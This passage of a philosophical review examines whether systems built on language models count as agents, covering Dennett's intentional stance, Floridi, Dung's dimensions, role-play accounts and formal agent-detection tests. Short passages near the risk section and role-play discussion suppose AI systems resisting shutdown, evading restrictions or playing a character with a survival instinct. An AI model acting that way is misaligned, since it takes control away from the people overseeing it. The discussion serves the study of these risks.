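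Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the test to two systems from 2023. The first is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, in which ChatGPT controls the characters. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, family and temperament. The software stores everything a character does in that character's memory, retrieves the relevant parts before each new action, and has the model summarise what has happened a few times per simulated day. One character, prompted to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others, three of whom invited more people. Some of those invited changed their plans for the day.

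The Smallville characters therefore have a history that shapes their goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could even call them genuine agents inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues compare them to animated Disney characters. The Smallville characters make mistakes with their memories, such as retrieving the wrong one or adding invented details.

Coscientist, a system by Boiko and colleagues, has a firmer connection to the real world. It combines the language model GPT-4 with four modules that search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. When a researcher asks for a particular chemical reaction, it works out the quantities and runs the experiment. But it can act only through those four modules, and it resets its memory after each experiment, so it cannot consult its history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining Smallville's memory with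 Coscientist's modules and letting the system write new modules for itself. They think such a system should count as a potential artificial agent, and that somebody might build one soon.

Other philosophers, including Symons and Abumusab, argue against any threshold of this kind, because agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that whether something is an agent makes a categorical difference to how we treat it. On their view, we trust agents but only rely on machines, and we keep fail-safes for machines. This reply shows that people sometimes need a cut-off, but not that there is a natural one. An employer trusts a new employee with a little money at first and more later, although the employee was an agent from the first day.

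### Derived meaning and the ability to commit

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) asks whether a language model could be morally responsible for its output. He argues that only an agent that can commit itself can be responsible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure. To commit itself, an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them, and must have mental states with a meaning of their own.

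The last condition rests on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something. If you see a dog in a yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the dog and means something to you. If there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C has derived intentionality, because it seems to be about something only because people made the thermometer and know how to read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

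Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. He draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could acquire meaning if each is defined only by other symbols. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around Harnad's problem without solving it, by using text whose meaning people have already tied to the world. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a reasoning model's intermediate steps take their meaning from that text and then shape the model's later output.

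Keshet's title refers to the random draw that picks each token. The network gives every candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. When T is 1, the probability of "yes" is 73%. It falls to 62% when T is 2 and rises to 88% when T is 0.5. A developer who changes the temperature makes "no" more or less common without giving the model any reason to prefer it. Keshet concludes that the random draw makes the output unpredictable but does not make the model its author.

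He is right about the draw, but if a language model chooses anything, it does so when the network computes the scores. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. That would leave open whether the network weighed any reasons in producing those scores.

Keshet says it had not. He argues that the scores reflect statistical patterns, and that the same is true of reasoning models. In his view, a system may generate several solutions and select the most common one without recognising any of them as a reason. He bases much of this on how models are trained, so he risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Experiments can help show what a trained network computes.

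In reply to the functionalist objection, Keshet argues that matching a person's input and output would not make a system's states meaningful to the system, and Block's imaginary machine supports this. But functionalists usually care about how a system is organised inside. Keshet answers that organisation is insufficient without intrinsic meaning, which functionalists dispute. He similarly treats the intentional stance as a useful method of prediction that shows nothing about what a system is.

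Intrinsic meaning is also hard to test for. Keshet points out that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without being committed to either view. If a later model wrote a careful reconciliation of the two, he could call that simulation too. He also says that the thermometer doesn't experience temperature, which makes his condition hard to separate from consciousness. Someone who is unsure whether a system is conscious will probably also be unsure whether its states mean anything to it.

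### One agent or many?

Before asking whether a system reasons or plans, we might ask whether there is a single thing there to do it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems built on language models struggle to meet this more basic requirement. Imagine one that negotiates a contract over a week. To treat it as a normal agent, the other side must be able to:

- tell it apart from its surroundings (identifiability)
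- recognise it from one moment to the next (continuity)
- recognise it again when the software restarts it the next day (persistence)
- describe it and its aims without contradiction (consistency).

Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulty to four features of the underlying model. It keeps no record of earlier calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change its answers, and it interacts with the world only through text. They think added software can reduce the resulting problems but can't eliminate them.

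If a model has only a single prompt and reply, an observer can't tell whether another reply came from the same agent. Adding the earlier conversation helps, but the agent's identity then depends on what somebody included, shortened or left out. External memory also helps, but two systems can share one model and parts of one memory. Tool calls leave a useful log, but the same instruction may lead to different calls. A planning module makes the steps more orderly, but a single contradictory token can undo a plan.

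People and companies change too, but they are still considered agents. Perrier and Bennett reply that people and companies have a firmer basis for their identity, since a person persists however others describe her and the law maintains a company's identity. But the company example weakens their case. If laws and records can maintain a company's identity, then a fixed memory, its own login details and a log of its actions might do the same for a deployed system. Perrier and Bennett also call the size of the problem largely an empirical question, but they offer no measurements.

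Barandiaran and Almendros also consider the view that identity doesn't matter as long as the system works. They accept this for low-risk uses but not for complicated, high-stakes tasks, where inconsistency can do damage. Their example is a system that is 98% accurate at making a cake but still leaves eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of success, and nobody corrects any errors, the chance of getting every step right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

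### More memory, continued learning or a body

Developers could change several features that these theories rely on by giving a system a longer memory, letting its weights keep changing as it works, or putting it in a robot. The theories' defenders don't all discuss each of these changes, so some of the answers below are inferences from their definitions.

| Theory | Longer memory | Continued learning | A body |
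|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No change | Meets part of the individuality condition | Matters only if the system has to act to keep itself going |
| "Up to" | Supplies a history | Helps, if it brings new skills and goals | Not required |
| Commitment | No change | Probably no change | Weakens the argument about meaning, but not the one about ownership |
| Unity | Helps, but is no cure | Might help, if the model gains a stable state of its own | Might make the system easier to identify |

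The "up to" theory's conclusion is the easiest to reverse. Perrier and Bennett note that models in a suitable environment can already create tools. A system that created tools, kept its notes for months and formed new goals from them would meet most of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirements.

The autonomy theory is harder to satisfy. If a model kept learning as it worked, its own activity would affect it, but engineers might still decide what counted as success. A robot body would let it move and sense the results, an ability that Barandiaran and Almendros say systems that only analyse images lack. They would still want the system to have something to lose. A robot that had to keep itself charged and repaired, and learned to do so better, would come closer to satisfying the theory. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether some new kind of digital agency is possible.

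Keshet's argument depends partly on models having little contact with anything except text. He says systems that also take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. Better sensors could change that, but neither they nor a longer record of what the system had said would show that it regards its actions as its own.

### Do human goals come from outside too?

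People evolved to feel hunger and fear, and they got many of their other aims from parents and teachers. If a goal that comes from outside can't be a person's own, people have few goals of their own. This is a good objection to the argument that language models aren't agents because engineers and users supplied their goals.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can accept the objection, because in their theory every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. Their test is whether the system then develops further goals from its own experience. Keshet can accept it too, because someone whose parents taught her to keep promises can still endorse or reject the rule. Perrier and Bennett ask whether a system's goals are stable, and a goal can be stable wherever it came from.

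The objection has more force against Barandiaran and Almendros, who count the external loss function against language models. Natural selection is external to a bacterium in much the same way, since it shaped the bacterium's ancestors but no bacterium is trying to satisfy it. So the origin of the goal can't be what distinguishes bacteria from language models. The better distinction is that a bacterium needs sugar now and will break down without it, while a model is no worse off for giving a bad answer. Barandiaran and Almendros's theory doesn't need goals to begin inside the agent, because they say an autonomous agent can accept commands and make external norms its own.

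The objection therefore defeats a common short argument but none of the four theories. It also means that each theory must explain how a goal that came from outside becomes one's own, and the four explanations differ.

### What the theories can tell us about risk

If Keshet is right, the people and institutions that design, deploy and use a model are responsible for its harmful outputs, not the model. If Perrier and Bennett are right, a system that behaved well in testing may behave differently when its prompt is reworded or its memory changes.

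Barandiaran and Almendros think that an agent able to create its own norms would be the most powerful kind of assistant and the most dangerous, because it could revolt. They suggest that the lack of this ability in present models may even be a deliberate safety feature. The autonomy theory might therefore offer some reassurance about revolt, but a system doesn't need its own norms to act as a rebellious agent would. Human writing includes many stories of machines that resist being switched off, and a purpose-structured system could reproduce that pattern in its tool calls. Experiments would have to establish how often this happens.

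None of the four theories limits what a system can do or reach, so the example of Morris's worm still applies. Birhane and McGann dismiss concerns about existential risk as "spurious" in a footnote to their discussion of engineers and language, but their argument that models lack human linguistic agency does not support that dismissal.

Agency is also not a reason to remove safeguards, since banks audit even their employees, who are agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil associate fail-safes with machines, and suggest that we could trust an agent like us to act unsupervised. At the end of their paper they are more cautious, and ask how much power anyone should give to such systems.

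A lack of agency can itself be dangerous. People in power have usually needed others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resist or rebel. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that language automata remove this check.

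## Theories on which language models are agents, at least of a limited kind

Some systems built on language models may be agents if agency depends on how a system behaves, and not on whether it has something at stake or can commit itself. AI researchers often take this view of agency for granted. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that they describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't ask how. But several philosophers have argued for the view, the first of them decades before language models existed.

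### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. Suppose you leave a knight undefended as bait. If the computer takes it, you can win a rook, which is worth more. There are three ways to work out whether the computer will take the knight.

- From the physical stance, you trace the electrical energy through the machine from your move to its reply, using the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation.
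- From the design stance, you assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow the instructions in its program. This is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for it, even for their designers.
- From the intentional stance, you treat the machine as a rational agent with information and goals. It has information about the position of the pieces, it has the goal of winning, and it can calculate far enough ahead to find the loss of the rook. So you predict that it will leave the knight alone.

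The third prediction takes a few seconds. It may be wrong, for example if the program only looks one move ahead. In that case you would lower your estimate of the program's skill and predict its next move differently.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that this method works. He thought the predictions would be the same whether people called the computer's information "beliefs" or something else. In *True Believers* (1981) he went further and held that any system whose behaviour the method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Keshet accepts that the method works, but not that every system it predicts well is a believer.

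The intentional stance works on many systems built on language models. Suppose a user asks a coding system to repair a program, and its first tool call returns the message "file not found". The physical stance is hopeless for predicting what the system will do next, and the design stance helps little because engineers designed the training process, not the computation it produced. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict that the system will look for the file elsewhere, and would probably be right. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious.

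A common objection is that the intentional stance turns almost everything into an agent. Even a thermostat would count, since we can say that it switches off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett himself raised the example of a lectern that stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. His reply is that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit, so we gained no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives us predictions that no other practical method would. Researchers have since proposed mathematical versions of this comparison between predictions made with and without the stance.

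The thermostat is a harder case. An engineer can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs, while someone else may find it useful to mention them, so whether a thermostat has beliefs might depend on who is predicting it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same problem for people by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict people particle by particle. Dennett answers that these Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers or vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Martians who saw only particles would not see what these movements have in common.

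Dennett accepts the thermostat as the simplest intentional system. Its states are barely about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. If it could also see people shivering, choose its fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would fit fewer other jobs, and we would have better grounds for saying that its states are about the room. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks instead for unity in the behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and "It is looking for food" states what these have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do.

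A coding system does fairly well on Bennett's test, since it may try several ways to find one file, such as searching folders, reading a log or asking the user. Its result on Dennett's test is less clear. The same weights can run a laboratory instrument or write a birthday poem, so the harness and the prompt do much to tie the system's words to particular things. This is another reason to apply the intentional stance to the deployed system rather than to the weights.

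### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The definition by Floridi and Sanders that covers both a person and an earthquake was only their starting point. In the same 2004 article they proposed three narrower criteria for an agent:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

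They hold that whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot and it answers differently for the rest of the conversation. An observer who considers only the conversation would say the chatbot has changed its rules and so is adaptable, while an engineer who also considers the weights would say the rules are the same and only the input has grown. Similarly, if a timer starts an agent loop every half hour, the loop is autonomous when the observer counts the timer as part of the system, but not when the observer considers the model alone.

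This explains why people who agree on every fact about a system can disagree about whether it is an agent. One reply to the objection that it allows any answer is that the purpose of the question determines the level. For example, someone who wants to know what a system could do to a company's records should choose a level that includes its timer, tools and permissions.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applies a similarly broad idea of agency to ChatGPT. He argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand or reflect. His examples of acting include solving problems and shaping outcomes, according to the announcement of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. Floridi thinks the separation matters for law and regulation, so he does not treat AI's lack of understanding as a reason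 to be less concerned, and he would rather ask what kind of agency AI is than whether it really thinks.

Critics have questioned both halves of his phrase. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, accepts that such systems solve problems, but points out that whether this counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects to the idea that ChatGPT learns and improves by itself. He describes it as a hugely expensive engineering exercise that firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct.

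Van Lier describes a chatbot and its user as one collaborative agent. She borrows the idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who analysed automated cars and weapons as junior partners under human authority. Her description is also an objection to Floridi, because the agent that produces a useful text includes an intelligent human. On her account, then, nobody has yet separated agency from intelligence.

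Her argument requires that a human still supervise at least part of the act. Suppose a user gives a coding system a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning, after the system has made 300 tool calls. The user could be said to have supervised the beginning and the end, as does a client who approves a builder's plans and inspects the finished house. But nobody would conclude from the client's supervision that the builder can act only as a component of the client.

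The system also relies less on the user's judgement in such a run. In a chat, the user rejects bad answers and rewords the prompt. Overnight, error messages and failed tests replace her feedback, and the system responds to them without her. People wrote the tests and the training text and chose the goal, so they share the credit and the responsibility, but that doesn't show that the system acts only jointly with them at every step. This weakens van Lier's objection. It doesn't prove Floridi right, because anyone who thinks that repairing a program takes intelligence can now say that the intelligence is in the system.

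### Agency by degrees

Other philosophers ask how much agency a system has, and of which kinds. Patrick Butlin's minimum comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make its total reward as large as possible:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Suppose one action earns a program 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing immediately but makes it possible to earn 5 points on the next step. A program that has learned to choose the second action has learned that a step can be worth taking just because of what it leads to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and considers it the mark of an agent. Millière and Buckner think that many systems built on language models arguably have it, particularly those trained on human preferences or equipped with memory.

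On this account, a network could become an agent partway through its training. During pre-training, it predicts each token of a text that somebody has already written, so its prediction has no effect on what comes next. It therefore doesn't learn to accept a worse result now for a better one later, but it can learn this from reinforcement learning on whole tasks. For example, a coding system may get no reward for opening a file but get one for the repair that follows.

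Butlin requires more for desires than for agency. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Designers specify the goals of most systems built on language models, so these systems might be agents without having desires.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) describes agency along five dimensions instead of using a single threshold. One system may have more agency than another on some dimensions and less on others, so asking which has more overall isn't always meaningful.

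The first dimension, goal-directedness, begins with Dennett's test: a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. Pocket calculators fail this test and bacteria pass. A higher level requires the system to choose by working out what would happen. For each action a, it would calculate an expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system does a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. A system that acts from habit skips this calculation and repeats whatever has usually gone well in similar situations.

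The most demanding dimension is intentionality, by which Dung means acting for reasons. Butlin argues that a program acts for reasons if it represents the likely results of its actions and chooses accordingly. Dung replies that this describes only the higher level of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons. He also assumes that consciousness isn't required, which he admits is controversial.

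Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models have the goal of predicting text accurately. He says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it acts only when prompted, and that models not connected to tools lack minimal efficacy. The other entries in the table come from applying his definitions to current systems, and some are debatable.

| Dimension | Base model (pre-training only) | Chatbot | Coding system in an agent loop |
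|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness**: attributing goals helps to predict it | Low: accurate text prediction | Moderate: a helpful answer | Higher: it tries another route when the first fails |
| **Autonomy**: it starts itself, and learns | None | None | Partial: it needs an instruction, then continues for many steps |
| **Efficacy**: it changes the world without a human in between | None | None: a reader has to act | Low to moderate, depending on permissions and supervision |
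| **Planning**: it takes steps for the sake of later ones | Doubtful | Minimal, if training rewarded whole replies | Moderate |
| **Intentionality**: it has beliefs and reflects on its reasons | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The largest differences are between the chatbot and the coding system, although both may use the same weights. But Dung's treatment of efficacy seems too strict for the coding system. He reserves high efficacy for systems that act directly on the physical world, and gives video-game programs a low score because their world is virtual. A company's payroll is also only data, but deleting it would affect everyone who expects to be paid.

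Chai and Railton's seven capacities overlap with these dimensions, but their scale starts lower. They count a motion-sensitive light switch's disposition to give a fixed response to a stimulus as the most basic form of agency, though not much of one. They describe a language model alone as a statistical model with no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts. Chatbots have some agency in generating responses, but can't act directly on the world. In Chai and Railton's example of a more capable system, an agent buying a cinema ticket might look up showings and reviews, consider what the user has liked before, and pay, all without further prompting.

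They also sort AI agents by where the agents perceive and act. Digital agents such as coding systems do both inside computers, and embodied agents such as robots do both in the physical world. Perceptual agents are in between. For example, a system in smart glasses can watch the wearer carry out a task and tell them what to do next, so it perceives the physical world but acts on it through a person. Dung would say this system has little efficacy, although a wearer who follows every instruction may do as much damage as a robot.

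Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the idea that agency is a measurable property of an individual. They think it emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal context. They add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the companies to the models. The warning is reasonable, but accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree don't have to shift blame. Chai and Railton place responsibility for AI agents with the producer or user for the near future, though they suggest that the law might one day hold such agents accountable, much as it fines or breaks up corporations, which also lack a unified mind. Engineers can also measure how many steps a system completes without help, regardless of whether the law treats it as an agent.

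### Do chatbots have beliefs and desires?

Dennett and Dung both connect agency with beliefs. Dennett looks for beliefs in behaviour, but other philosophers examine what happens inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether these states work as beliefs.

Millière and Buckner give two conditions that most theories of representation share. A state of the system must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". To test the first condition, researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. To test the second, they can remove this information from the activity and check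 whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb. Experiments of this kind support the claim that language models represent grammar. Whether these models also represent the world outside language is more controversial.

Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong reasons to think that language models have internal states meeting the main conditions for representation, but consider it debatable whether these states are full beliefs. A person who believes there is milk in the fridge will say so when asked, look there when she wants some and be surprised if it is gone. The same belief combines with different desires in different situations. A model, however, may change its answer when someone rewords the question, which makes it harder to attribute stable beliefs to it.

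Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a stronger conclusion by starting from ordinary speech. They argue that people mean it literally when they say a chatbot has answered their question, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so people are justified in attributing those to the chatbot too. But people attribute mental states very freely in ordinary speech. Dennett, for example, recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

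### The character and the network

A model's answers may be unstable because the beliefs they express belong to different characters in its text. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a training corpus has no single set of beliefs or aims, because many people wrote it, but that the writers of each document had their own. Inferring what sort of person is writing a document helps a model predict how it continues. A model can therefore represent an agent without being one, and a different prompt may lead it to represent a different agent.

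*Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, compared a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern how people move but have no plans. In the essay's account, the model similarly governs how the text of a character, or "simulacrum", unfolds, and only the character pursues goals.

In a related proposal, *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the part without applying them literally to the network. Their example is the game of twenty questions. An honest human player picks one object at the start, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to regenerate its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

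This account fits base models best, because they can continue a villain's diary as easily as a saint's. Chat training and reinforcement learning make one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. If training also rewards success at long tasks, it reinforces whatever behaviour completes them, and that behaviour may persist when the character's name or manner changes. If it does, the network itself has something like a goal, and the comparison with the laws of physics fits less well.

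The account also changes the question of agency once the character's text contains tool calls, because those calls can have real effects. If somebody replaces the harmless prop in a stage poisoning with real poison, the other actor dies, whether or not anyone on stage wanted him dead. Similarly, a harness checks a command's format and permissions, but not whether the command expresses the network's goal or only a character's.

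Even if only the character is an agent, the deployed system can do what such an agent would do. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do serious harm. If the goal belongs to the character, as their account holds, developers looking for the cause of such harm need to know what in the prompt or training brings that character out.

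### Questions for experiment

Several of these theories make predictions that researchers can test without first agreeing on a definition of agency. For Dennett, attributing a goal to a system should let researchers predict what it does in situations unlike those that first suggested the goal. If a simpler description, such as "it repeats the last command that worked", predicts the behavior equally well, attributing the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

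Dung's distinction between habit and goal-directed control also suggests a test that psychologists have long used on animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops immediately has taken the value of the outcome into account. One could tell a coding system halfway through a task that nobody needs the result any more and see whether it changes what it does.

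Beliefs are harder to test for. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is consistent with the model's other such states, can be read by the same method across subjects, and guides what the model writes. In experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably learned to detect a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. The probes failed, but a better method might still find beliefs in the model.

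Researchers could test the role-play account by having the same model play several characters, each with the same tools. If a tendency to evade restrictions appears under only one character, developers may be able to remove it by changing the prompt. If it appears under all of them, developers would have to change the training or limit what the tools can do.

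## Formal tests that separate an agent from an input-output device

Dennett thought we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it, but he left observers to judge when it does. Since 2018 several groups, many of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Their work bears on the input-output argument because it defines "agent" and "device" precisely and shows what evidence would favour one description over the other.

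### Two explanations of the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats a system as a box that receives an input and returns an output at each step. An observer records the inputs and outputs and tries to explain them in two ways. A device explanation is a rule that gives the output directly, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the output that best achieves it.

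Let M_d(y | x) be the average probability that the device rules give to the recorded outputs, with each rule weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. Let M_g(y | x) be the same average over possible goals. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds of explanation, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

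An observer who does start with a preference can multiply the prior odds by the ratio of M_g to M_d.

In a made-up example, a walker on a grid can move north, south, east or west. Its supposed goal is a long way due east, and it makes ten moves, all of them east. If a goal-seeker makes the right move with probability 0.9, the probability of ten right moves is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a device that moves at random, it is 0.25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even an observer who had thought the random device 1,000 times more likely beforehand should now think the goal-seeker about 366 times more likely.

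The random device was easy to beat, though. A device that follows the rule "always go east" and slips as often as the goal-seeker would also give the ten moves a probability of 0.35, so the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the device, even after another hundred moves east.

To tell the two apart, the observer has to move the goal. Suppose it is now due north. The goal-seeker goes north with probability 0.9. The device goes north only when it slips, which has probability 0.1/3 if it slips equally often in each of the three directions other than east. Each move north therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-seeker by 27. Three such moves multiply them by 27³, or 19,683, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against the goal-seeker into about 20 to 1 in its favour. If the walker keeps going east, each move multiplies the odds in favour of the device by 27.

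Orseau and colleagues tested their own version on a triangle moving around a maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their devices could respond only to the square in front and the last move, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ rules. The test favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. It also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because the detour counted for less when the balloon was that hard to reach. It strongly favoured the device explanation when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, but the test gave the device explanation a probability of 92%.

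The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the hypothetical agent had to keep a single goal, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the odds for the same path favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

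### One system, two correct descriptions

Moving the goal rules out "always go east", but not every device. A device could use a table that lists the move a goal-seeker would make for each combination of walker and goal positions. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the table needs 100 million entries. This device works like Block's conversation machine on a smaller scale. It would follow the goal wherever the observer put it, so no amount of watching could distinguish it from the goal-seeker.

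The two descriptions do differ in length. One of the weightings that Orseau and colleagues propose gives a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a rule that takes n bits to write down, so each extra bit halves the weight. A table with 100 million entries then has almost no weight compared with "move towards the goal". But a longer description can still be true, and here both describe the walker's moves correctly.

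Orseau and colleagues' best example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network takes a board position and returns a move. They call this network "entirely reactive", but it plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's usual search through future positions. We could describe it with a huge list of weights or, much more briefly, by saying that it wants to win. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

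Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of description for the same system. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's policy π(a | h) as the probability that it takes action a after history h, meaning everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far. The agent's objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

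Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible runs. The policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and J is its score. A policy that maximizes J is still such a mapping, and it is also goal-directed in the sense that it does as well as possible by that measure.

A system that only turns input into output may still pursue a goal. This does not show that any language model does, since many mappings do badly on every goal anyone would think to propose. Researchers have to examine which mapping a particular system computes to find out.

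Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object that words such as "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing mathematically specific to an account of a model's computations, and can obscure them. They are right that "it wants to win at Go" doesn't describe the arithmetic inside the policy network. But an opponent can use that description to predict what kind of move the system will make, which nobody could do by reading the weights.

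### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach, which is based only on what a system actually does and could therefore lead someone to mistake a lucky fit for a goal.

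Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start going left. It would also go left if the experimenter kept q the same and changed p to 0.25. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

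In symbols, let R be the mouse's decision rule, m a feature of how the world works (such as q), and z everything else, which the experimenter holds fixed. The experimenter sets m to two different values and checks whether

P(R | do(m = m₁, z)) ≠ P(R | do(m = m₂, z))

The word "do" means that the experimenter sets these values rather than observing them. If the two sides differ, the rule depends on that feature of the world. The experimenter then repeats the test with the mouse's choice disconnected from its consequences, so that the mouse ends up in the same square whatever it does. If the rule still changes when the cheese moves, the mouse wasn't adapting to get the cheese.

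Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best available option, and the experimenter must be able to make them aware of every change.

The test matters for safety because it can distinguish a side effect from an influence that a system's policy is adapted to produce. For example, a system that recommends articles might push people towards extreme views because extreme readers are easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. A change in how recommendations affect people would then change the predictions, and therefore the policy that training produces, so the incentive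 might remain.

By this definition, many so-called agents aren't agents. A thermostat, for example, would carry on as before if its heater started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy is frozen after training. This might seem to support people who deny that language models are agents, since a model's weights don't change while it runs.

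However, a deployed system can change its behavior without changing its weights. Suppose a coding system uses a tool to archive old files, and the tool starts deleting them instead. If the harness includes a log of earlier runs in the next prompt, the system may stop using the tool. Whether that counts as a new decision rule depends on Floridi and Sanders's level of abstraction, because an observer can choose whether to treat the log as part of the input.

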